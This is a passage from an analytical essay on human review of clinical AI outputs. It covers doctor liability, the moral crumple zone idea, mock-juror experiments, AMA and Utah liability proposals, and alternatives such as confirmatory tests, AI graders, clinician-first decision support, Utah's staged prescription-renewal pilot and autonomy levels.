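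The step from diagnosis to treatment is convincing, since no forecast can settle whether surgery is worth it to a frail patient. The step about having a stake is weaker, because the patient has a much larger stake than the doctor and on that ground alone should own the decision. Parsons and Rodman do want doctors to make hard choices together with patients, and a patient usually needs someone with medical knowledge to explain the options. Part of the doctor's responsibility is therefore to help the patient choose well.

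Parsons and Rodman's argument also supports a somewhat different rule, which makes a doctor responsible for the treatment decision without requiring them to approve each output that feeds into it. In example C, a cardiologist could say, "The software labels this heart sound abnormal, it is wrong about one time in ten, and I think we should start treatment now." The cardiologist would then be responsible for the decision to treat without having confirmed the label. A hospital that followed this rule might ask for a signature on the treatment plan, with the label listed as unconfirmed evidence.

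Sometimes the output is itself the decision, as with a drafted chemotherapy order, and then the two signatures would be the same. If the hospital's protocol is to treat every patient whose label is abnormal, the cardiologist makes a separate decision only on paper, which Parsons and Rodman wouldn't count as ownership.

### A thyroid nodule

The opposing argument is that holding the doctor accountable demands too little of everyone else. In *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this form of oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe.

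The article opens with an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. Each choice exposes the doctor to something:

| | If the nodule is benign | If the nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept the flag** | The patient has an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure | The patient gets treatment in time |
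| **Override the flag** | The patient avoids the procedure, but the doctor has to document and justify the decision and reassure the patient | Diagnosis comes late, and the doctor may be liable for the delay |

Overriding the AI takes the doctor time, even when the doctor is right. Accepting a false alarm harms the patient, but the doctor can defend it as caution.

Doctors have always had to deal with conflicting evidence, and an endocrinologist who disagreed with a radiologist's report would face much the same choice. But the radiologist has examined the patient's scan, can discuss it by phone and is accountable for the report. A software developer usually isn't available to discuss a single nodule, and its contract may leave the doctor with both the final decision and the liability.

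The nodule is also an easier case than the ones the validation rule covers. The endocrinologist can compare the flag with an ultrasound image, and a biopsy could test it, at some burden to the patient. The cardiologist in example C has no image or available test, and listening doesn't help check the label. If the endocrinologist's position is difficult, the cardiologist's is worse.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. This slightly overstates the EU's position, since its AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve each result, but that doesn't affect their main objection. They think regulators assume that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably correct complex software, which makes clinicians the final guarantors of its safety. The experiments with planted errors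 support their doubt that clinicians can reliably correct the software.

Parsons and Rodman could agree with nearly all of this. A doctor can be responsible for deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy, while the developer is responsible for how often the software's flags are wrong. The two articles conflict only if a hospital or court takes the doctor's responsibility for the decision to include responsibility for the software's mistakes.

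### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human is wrongly blamed for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

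One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of a light in the control room. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame went to the operators.

An unverifiable AI output resembles that light, because the person who relies on it can't see what it stands for. The rule lets the reviewer refuse any output, but they lack the knowledge to use that control well. The same was largely true of the operators at Three Mile Island, who could have closed another valve if they had understood the situation. A lack of knowledge therefore seems enough for Elish's idea to apply.

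The comparison fails in one respect, because the operators didn't know that the light could mislead them, whereas a reviewer under the validation rule is supposed to know that nobody can check the output. Someone who knowingly relies on unconfirmed information bears some responsibility, and how much depends on whether they had a reasonable alternative. A doctor who chooses to use the heart-sound software in private practice could decide not to use it. A hospital doctor who must use it, must sign within the hour and has no access to an echocardiogram can only guess whether to accept the label, since rejecting it isn't safe either. Elish's idea fits the hospital doctor very well but the private doctor only partly.

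A doctor is a crumple zone only if blaming the doctor also protects somebody else. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one legal example, a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a term is easy to write, and a mandatory sign-off would give the developer a record that a doctor made the final decision.

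Courts don't always accept this. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the US are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Public Citizen (2026), a US campaign group, complained to Utah's AI office that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. But it still wants prescriptions and diagnoses to be attributable to a clinician whose oversight is "substantive, not symbolic".

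### What mock jurors decided

In two experiments with mock jurors, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how AI affects blame. In both, the jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan, then decided whether to side with the patient who sued.

The first experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025 and had 652 participants. Nonalgorithmic gives these results:

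| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The flag raised the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points, although the radiologist missed the same bleed either way. That may be fair, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning has more reason to look again than one who received none.

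The last row is harder to justify. Suppose one scan in 20 shows a bleed. A flag that is right half the time raises the chance of a bleed from 5% to 50%, which is a very strong reason to look again. Yet jurors who learned about the false alarms were, if anything, more lenient than jurors in the case without AI. They may have wrongly taken "half of its flags are false alarms" to mean that the AI was useless.

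In the second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the AI flagged the bleed in both versions of the case, but the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, lists 282 participants. About 75% sided against the radiologist who read the scan once, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be modest.

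AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. This is a little odd, since the radiologist in the story disagreed with the machine. Perhaps jurors gave credit for the extra effort of a second reading. Bernstein and colleagues expect two readings to take longer but reduce anchoring and automation bias. That expectation is theoretical, and judging first did not help Schlicker and colleagues' participants overall. Double reading could therefore improve a hospital's position in court while doing little for its patients.

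Neither experiment can predict real verdicts. Real jurors hear both sides' experts and deliberate with each other, so a patient favoured by 56% of individuals doesn't have a 56% chance of winning. Most malpractice disputes also never reach a jury. In both experiments, the bleed was visible on the scan. Jurors might be kinder to a cardiologist who approved a label that nobody could have judged, or they might not understand how that differs from a case with a visible bleed.

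### Why a reviewer might agree with the AI

The published figures cover a radiologist who overrode a correct AI warning, but not one who followed a wrong warning. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that it is also unknown whether double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. But a doctor who hears only that juries punish people for ignoring the AI has a fairly clear incentive to follow it.

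The thyroid nodule shows how strong it could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnecessary biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 9. If q is the chance of cancer, a biopsy is better for the patient when

q × 9 > (1 − q) × 1,

which means when q is above 10%. Now suppose that the doctor gives the prospect of being sued for overriding a correct flag a weight of 10, on top of the harm to the patient. The 9 becomes 19, and the doctor will order a biopsy whenever q is above 5%. Patients whose chance of cancer is between 5% and 10% then have biopsies that they would be better off without.

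The threat of liability matters most when the doctor is unsure, because a doctor who is certain that a nodule is benign has little to fear from overriding the AI. A reviewer who has nothing to check an output against is almost always unsure. If such reviewers always agree with the AI, the hospital pays them to sign off on outputs without catching any errors.

Agreeing with the AI would sometimes be good for patients, if it is much more accurate than the doctor. But Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that AI mistakes can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made without AI. Fear of a lawsuit would make such errors more likely.

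The pressure to follow AI may also grow. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the standard of care, the legal measure of what a reasonable doctor would do, may come to include AI. If most radiologists use a tool and follow its flags, a radiologist who goes against one will find that decision harder to justify.

Telling jurors how often the tool is wrong would counteract some of this, but only if the error rate is available. Because the federal disclosure duty is ending, a doctor who needs a false alarm rate in court may depend on the disclosure terms the hospital negotiated in its contract.

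### Two proposals for dividing the liability

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's reasoning that doctors can't fairly be the last barrier against harm from AI tools when they have little say in how companies build those tools and hospitals introduce them. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Under these clauses a customer agrees to cover the vendor's legal losses, so a hospital that signs one can end up paying for the developer's mistake.

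In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Utah's draft, posted the same month, protects clinicians differently.

| | AMA | Utah draft |
|---|---|---|
| **When the clinician has protection** | The physician used the product as intended | The system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error |
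| **Form of protection** | A legal shield from liability | A presumption that the clinician met the standard of care, which the patient can overturn |
| **The developer** | Must carry adequate liability insurance and disclose limitations and performance | Gets no protection, and is liable as a health care provider if it controls a system that acts before review |
| **The hospital** | Is responsible for harmful errors by products that it requires staff to use | Gets no protection for how it selects, sets up or monitors a tool, and can't make using one a condition of employment |

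Under both proposals, the patient's family in example C would seek redress from the developer or the hospital, which had some chance to find out how often the software fails. The cardiologist used the software as intended, and nothing on the screen could have revealed that the label was wrong.

The Utah draft and the AMA's policy may lead to different results in example A, where a doctor approves the draft that says "daily" without opening the prescription. Under the Utah draft, the patient's lawyer could argue that a reasonable provider would have caught the error, and would probably win. Under the AMA's policy, the result depends on what "as intended" means. If the developer's instructions require doctors to compare every draft with the prescription, the doctor is not protected. If they call only for a doctor's approval, the doctor may be protected after a nominal review. Developers would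 then have a reason to write long instructions that nobody has time to follow, since any departure from them would make the doctor liable.

The Utah test seems better suited to the validation rule because it depends on what the reviewer could have detected. But it may change less than it appears to, because a patient who sues for malpractice already has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care, and the presumption mostly restates that. In practice, it might help by persuading doctors and their insurers that doctors won't be liable for errors nobody could see. As Nonalgorithmic points out, a jury would still decide case by case what was reasonably detectable.

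The presumption also covers only one of the endocrinologist's two risks, that of acting on an output that turns out to be wrong. Under the draft, not using AI isn't in itself a breach, but, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, the draft has no matching presumption for a clinician who reasonably overrides an output that turns out to be right. The mock-jury results suggest that clinicians need protection most in this second case. A legislature that wanted honest reviews could extend the presumption to reasonable overrides.

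The condition that the system showed no sign of a problem creates another awkward incentive. If a deterioration score appears with a note that the potassium result is missing, the nurse who acts on it may lose the presumption. A score without the note is therefore legally safer for the nurse, although it is worse for the patient. The draft partly offsets this incentive by keeping the hospital liable for choosing a tool that hides missing data, so the hospital's lawyers should prefer the version with the note.

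The AMA has an obvious interest in limiting doctors' liability, and there is some tension in its position. Its chief executive, John Whyte, insists in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". The profession is asking for a lot if it wants both the final decision and a shield from its consequences. The two demands are compatible if doctors answer for treatment decisions and companies answer for their products, as the October framework proposes, but not if the shield also covers careless approval. A complete shield would also weaken Parsons and Rodman's argument, because they defend the clinician's role partly by pointing to the clinician's stake in the outcome. Doctors would lose a large part of that stake, though they would still risk their reputations and their relationships with patients.

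When a system acts before a clinician reviews the result, Utah would let a patient recover full damages from any one of the parties in control, without having to prove how the fault was divided between the developer and the hospital. Baker Donelson, a law firm, describes two broadly similar federal proposals. A bipartisan Senate bill would let people sue AI developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and a discussion draft would treat an organisation as a developer if it substantially modifies a system.

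The Utah draft defines a controller as anyone who can in practice set up, steer, restrict or switch off the system, even if that isn't formally their job. Nonalgorithmic asks whether that could include a hospital. Read literally, the definition could also include a ward doctor who is able to switch the system off. Safety engineers want the people who oversee AI to be able to stop it, and the EU's AI Act requires makers to give them that ability. If having that ability made doctors liable for the full damages, they would have good reason to ask the hospital to remove it.

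The developer's liability also depends on whether the sign-off in example C counts as meaningful review. If it does, the software is assistive, and the developer faces ordinary claims and can point to a doctor's recorded approval. If it doesn't, the developer could be liable for the label as a health care provider would be. The developer therefore has a financial reason to want a signature on every label, whether or not the signer can judge it.

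## What could replace or supplement case-by-case review

Approval from someone who can't judge an AI output may protect the developer better than the patient, so a hospital has good reason to look for alternatives. The hospital could make the output checkable, limit the harm a wrong output can do, or apply human judgment somewhere other than in case-by-case review.

| Alternative | What it changes | Where it works badly |
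|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory test | Checkability | Urgent decisions, and patients whom the software labels healthy |
| Links to source evidence | Checkability | Omissions and forecasts |
| A second AI system as checker | Checkability, if the checker has outside evidence | Errors that both systems make |
| Clinician decides first, AI flags possible mistakes | Risk, because the AI no longer sets the starting point | Clinicians who dismiss correct flags |
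| Withholding the output | Risk | Patients whom a correct output would have helped |
| Approval after the consultation | Checkability, by giving the reviewer more time | Urgent decisions |
| Staged release and sampling | The need for a human in each case | Rare errors |

### Confirmatory tests

Some software can estimate from an ordinary ECG whether the heart pumps too weakly, which doctors generally can't see in the trace. An echocardiogram can then show whether the estimate is right. In *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), Yao, Rushlow and colleagues randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to see the software's results or work without them. The trial covered 22,641 adults, and the software flagged about 6% of them.

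| | Teams that saw the results | Teams that did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram** | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| **Flagged patients with a new diagnosis within 90 days** | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| **All patients who had an echocardiogram** | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| **All patients with a new diagnosis within 90 days** | 2.1% | 1.6% |

For every 1,000 patients, the teams that saw the results ordered about ten more echocardiograms and made about five more diagnoses. If every diagnosis came from a scan, about 39% of the flagged patients these teams scanned had the condition. A doctor asked to approve each flag would have had little basis for telling which of those patients had it.

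With the invented numbers used earlier, a test that finds every error could cost almost six times as much as a review and still be the better choice. Accepting every output costs 5 per output, and using a reviewer who catches 60% of errors lowers that to 2.975. The review itself costs only 0.5, but the test is better as long as it costs less than 2.975, including any harm from waiting.

But half of the flagged patients had no scan, even when their doctors saw the flag. A hospital that relies on confirmatory tests has to make sure they happen. The software also left about 940 of every 1,000 patients unflagged, and a hospital can't scan them all to find the cases the software missed. It could scan a random sample to estimate how often the software misses the condition, but this would directly help few of the unflagged patients.

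### Links to the source, and programs that follow them

AI-written text can usually be checked against the patient's record, much as other outputs can be checked with an echocardiogram. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes that AI agents prepare packages of routine work and link each item to its source, so that a clinician can check it quickly. The paper is an opinion piece and covers only low-risk work that follows a protocol, but the same links would be useful for riskier text. If the methotrexate draft showed the prescription beside the word "daily", the reviewer could find the error with little searching.

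A link to a source shows where a statement came from but not what the text left out. It can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The dermatology physicians usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

Software can do some of the work of comparing an output with its source. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe a system that uses fixed rules to check dates, identifiers and numbers against the source. It accepts a date in a different format but flags a serial number with one wrong character. For ordinary sentences, it measures how close the meaning is to something in the source and passes doubtful cases to a person.

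The system detected over 83% of the fabricated details in the first group, which had the easier claims, and 72% in the second. Sigloch and Benzmüller tested it on reports about damaged medical devices, so it could perform quite differently on patient records. A program that only has to compare one drafted dose with one prescription should do better, if it finds the right prescription.

### A second AI system as the checker

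Hospitals could also ask another language model to grade the output. This is cheap and seems to work best on tasks that are already fairly easy to check. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* covers 49 studies and gives ranges for how well AI graders agreed with human experts, mostly on scales where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Task | Agreement with experts |
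|---|---|
| **Structured documentation** | 0.82–0.93 |
| **Partly structured assessments** | 0.64–0.79 |
| **Complex reasoning** | 0.47–0.71 |

The low figures for complex reasoning are partly due to disagreement among clinicians. In one benchmark, AI graders agreed with clinicians at 0.47, while clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43. When experts disagree that much, nobody can tell how good the grader is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and likewise found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many of them, but agreement varied widely between tasks.

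High average agreement can hide the errors that matter most, because a grader may miss the same things as the model it grades. This is most likely when the same company made both models. In 27 of the 49 studies, researchers used only OpenAI's GPT models as graders.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a second model, used as a checker, misses 20 of them. If another checking model also missed 20% and its misses were independent, only four errors would get past both checkers. But if 15 of the 20 missed errors come from a gap in knowledge that all three models share, the second checker will miss those 15 as well. A hospital that assumed independence would then expect four errors to get through when at least 15 do.

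Using a checker from another company may reduce this problem, but companies train their models on much of the same medical literature. A better approach is to give the checker evidence that the first model did not produce. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) does this for diagnoses of lung disease. Cao and Chen built a profile of each disease from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists the findings that support the disease, the findings that count against it, the diseases it resembles, and the tests a doctor needs before diagnosing it.

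When a model proposes a diagnosis, VeriDx compares the model's reasoning with the profile and marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated. For a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, it checks for imaging evidence and other possible causes of the breathlessness. If nobody has looked for a finding, VeriDx treats it as unresolved rather than absent.

A clinician can use an unresolved item to decide which test to order, so it is more useful than a low grade. But a patient can meet every requirement in the guidelines and still have a different condition. The approach also requires written reasoning to compare with a profile, so it wouldn't work for the heart-sound classifier in example C, which provides only a label.

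### The clinician decides first and the AI flags mistakes

In another design, the clinician makes the decision first, and the AI then warns of possible mistakes. This lowers the risk from a missing warning, because the patient still gets the care the clinician chose.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this at the 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients independently after a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read their notes in the background. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a small one and red for a critical one (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

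One of the clinical officers, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and thought he had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The AI pointed her to evidence she could check herself, so it didn't have to be right about the defect. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, people judged heart sounds before seeing an AI's label. Answering first did not help, perhaps because the label gave them nothing to check.

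The trial's main result was inconclusive. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups, with one contributing 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group. Bilal Mateen, a researcher on the trial, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

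An expert panel that reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly. But the panel worked from the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in them, so some of the improvement may reflect more complete notes rather than better care. The researchers found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly. An earlier study of the tool, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), was more encouraging. Devex reports that the study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits.

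The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases.

These clinicians seem to have erred mostly by ignoring good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. The panel may have been too harsh, since it had only the records and, unlike the clinicians, had not seen the patients. But if the panel was even roughly right, letting clinicians decide first protects patients from bad advice partly by making all advice easier to ignore, including good advice.

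A green light is also an AI output, and a false one could reassure a clinician who would otherwise have looked again. The panel's safety review covered red alerts, so it can't show how often green lights were wrong. Because the trial compared AI with no AI, it can't show whether patients do better when the clinician or the AI decides first.

### Withholding the output or not using the tool

A system can withhold its least certain outputs. Suppose a classifier produces 1,000 labels, 50 of them wrong, and withholds the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. If those 200 include 30 of the errors, the error rate among the labels that doctors see falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, the 200 will include about ten errors and the rate will stay at about 5%. A hospital therefore has to test the scores before relying on them, and keep testing them, because a broken system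 may give high scores to wrong labels.

When the system withholds a label, the patient gets the care they would have had without the system, provided the hospital still offers that care. The withheld cases will also tend to be the hard ones, which doctors most want help with.

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting the AI act alone on some cases and support a clinician on the rest. This saves the clinician's time for cases where it may be more useful. But nobody reviews the cases the AI handles alone, so the hospital needs good evidence that it has assigned the right cases to the AI.

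A hospital could decide whether to allow a use of AI at all by asking whether it could recover from a failure. Liu and Liu (2026) suggest this in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* for AI that takes part in physical care, such as surgery or moving patients in bed. They would require evidence that a system is competent, but would also base what it may do on whether staff could notice a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat the harm, and on whether the harm would stay within limits. If a use does not meet these conditions, the hospital should restrict, redesign or refuse it.

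Hospitals could restrict the use of AI outputs according to whether an error could be reversed. This idea is untested, but it suits outputs that nobody can check, because a hospital can often tell whether it could recover from an error without knowing whether one has occurred. An unnecessary visit from the emergency team ends when the team leaves, but surgeons cannot undo the removal of a healthy organ. If an uncheckable output would lead directly to something irreversible, the safest choice may be not to use it for that decision. That would be a bad choice if clinicians would make more serious errors without the output, so the hospital still has to compare the likely errors with and without it.

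### Approval after the consultation

A patient waiting in the room or in a chat window puts pressure on the reviewer. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a way to remove that pressure. Their system, a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, asks the patient about symptoms and history but may not give individual medical advice. It then writes a summary with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. A primary care physician later reviews the summary and decides what to tell the patient.

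The researchers tried this in 60 simulated text consultations, with actors as patients. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other primary care physicians took histories under the same ban on advice, and a physician again reviewed their work. The AI took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after the physician's review were also better. Review took less time than full consultations by physicians in earlier work.

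The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who can normally give advice while taking a history. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. Better drafts alone could also explain the better final decisions, so the result doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught.

A physician who approves the AI's output after the consultation has time to compare the summary with the transcript and find a symptom that the AI left out, but has little other new evidence. If the AI never asked about chest pain, the physician has to contact the patient to find out. Delayed approval is therefore best for problems that can wait a few hours, and the system needs a reliable way to recognise the ones that can't.

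### Utah's prescription renewals

Review can also shrink as a system builds a track record. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a company whose AI has handled prescription renewal requests since January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The AI is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or prescribe controlled substances. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its contract.

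The plan has three phases:

| Phase | Requests in each group of medicines | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | First 250 | All of them, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| **Two** | Next 1,000 | All of them, soon after the prescription goes out |
| **Three** | All later requests | A random sample of about 10% |

Sampling would thus take over after 1,250 requests in a group, if the results are good enough. Fortune (2026) also reports that the first threshold applies to each category of medicine, but Healthesystems describes the first 250 as patients in the whole pilot. If Healthesystems is right, there would be far fewer reviews before the AI acts alone, and perhaps almost none for a less common medicine.

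Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* adds that the AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, for example when the patient needed a new blood test. When the physicians did not agree with a recommendation, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

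Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and physicians would want more information for about 65 of them. In Phase Three, most of those 65 would go to the pharmacy without that information, though it might rarely change the decision. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

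Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained, reports that the service received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, but the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so the two figures probably measure different things. Doctronic says its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. Its own physicians did the early reviews, although the state has started an independent one.

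In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good defence of Phase One, but it can't justify the later phases. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

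The early reviews can find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, there is a 78% chance that none appears in the first 250 requests, and a 29% chance that none appears in the first 1,250. Sampling also misses errors. If physicians review one renewal in ten at random, about ten errors will have occurred, on average, by the time one turns up in the sample, even if the physicians recognise every error they see. This is tolerable when each error does little harm, but less so when a single error can kill. Utah's own draft law would not count sampling as meaningful review.

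Staged release also depends on reviewers who can judge the outputs. A physician can compare a prescription renewal with the existing prescription and ask for a blood test. If 250 cardiologists each approved a heart-sound label that they couldn't assess, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the labels were accurate.

### Fewer readings in breast screening

The strongest evidence that fewer human readings can be safe comes from a Swedish trial that measured patient outcomes, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026). Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the trial, an AI system scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the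 areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

About 106,000 women took part. The researchers counted the cancers that radiologists found at screening and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed in the two years before the next screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Share found at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |

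AI-supported reading caused no more false alarms and, in interim results, reduced the number of readings by 44%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that AI lowers the rate of interval cancers, but a large increase is unlikely.

Interval cancers are a much better measure than agreement with a doctor. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a tumour, they agree, but the cancer may still be diagnosed a year later and counted. Collecting 175 interval cancers required 106,000 women and two years of follow-up, and most hospitals couldn't run such a trial for each tool they buy.

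A radiologist still read every mammogram and could see both the image and the AI's score. The trial supports removing one of two readings when the risk is low, but it did not test removing the only human review, which Utah plans to do for most renewals.

### From confirmed to delegated action

Utah's phases and the Swedish trial both change how much a system may do without a person, and hospitals need a way to describe such changes. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, illustrated with hypothetical examples.

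| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **A0** | Informational support | The system displays a patient's latest blood results |
| **A1** | Advisory decision support | It suggests that the patient may have an infection |
| **A2** | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares an antibiotic order, which waits for a doctor's approval |
| **A3** | Bounded delegated action | It renews a prescription by itself, within set limits |
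| **A4** | Adaptive autonomous management | It adjusts a patient's insulin over several weeks |

The boundary between A2 and A3 matters most for the validation rule. At A2, a person must give explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation before each action takes effect, whereas at A3 the system acts without it. Doctronic would cross this boundary at the start of Phase Two, because physicians would still review every renewal but only after the prescription had gone out. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the step from advice to delegated action as the critical one.

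A level applies to one task and action in one workflow, so the same product can be at A1 for one job and A3 for another. For each such use, Liu and Liu want a hospital to write down what the system may do and under what conditions, and to justify that authority with evidence from the place where it will be used. If the conditions no longer hold, the hospital should lower the level or suspend the system. This is a proposal, and nobody yet knows whether two assessors would give the same system the same level.

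As with Utah's definition of meaningful review, the word "informed" is a problem for outputs that nobody can check. A hospital could move the system down to A1, or up to A3 and supervise it as a system that acts alone. Moving it down will often be better, because no order then waits for a click and the doctor can treat the output as one uncertain finding among others. Liu and Liu also stress that more autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

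### Applying the options to examples A, B and C

For the methotrexate reply in example A, a program should compare the drug, dose and frequency in the draft with the prescription and block any mismatch. A pharmacist or doctor can handle the blocked drafts and any messages that can't be answered from the prescription. A patient who mentions mouth ulcers, for example, may be showing signs of methotrexate poisoning and needs a clinician quickly. At night, the system can withhold the draft and send a fixed message with the on-call service's number. Once the hospital has measured how many errors get past the program, it could let simple replies go out and review only a sample. However, it would need far more than 250 cases to rule out a fatal error rate of one in 1,000.

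In example B, no test can settle the forecast in time and waiting for approval delays help, so a high deterioration score should go straight to the emergency team as a request to see the patient. Nurses should keep doing their usual rounds and be able to call the team themselves whatever the score, which protects patients whose scores are falsely low. To learn whether the software helps, the hospital could introduce it on some wards before others, in random order, and compare deaths and emergency transfers to intensive care. This comparison works even though treating patients makes it hard to tell whether any one score was right.

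In example C, the hospital should order an echocardiogram when the software labels a heart sound or ECG abnormal, and wait for the result if waiting is safe. It should also scan a random sample of patients with normal labels to find out how many diseased hearts the software misses. A second AI system that analyses the same recording would add little. When no scan can come back in time, the software can show the doctor the label as advice, together with its error rate in similar patients, and the doctor can decide on treatment from the other evidence. If the hospital has no such error rate, or if the treatment could do irreversible harm and the label would be the main reason for giving it, the software should not show the label.
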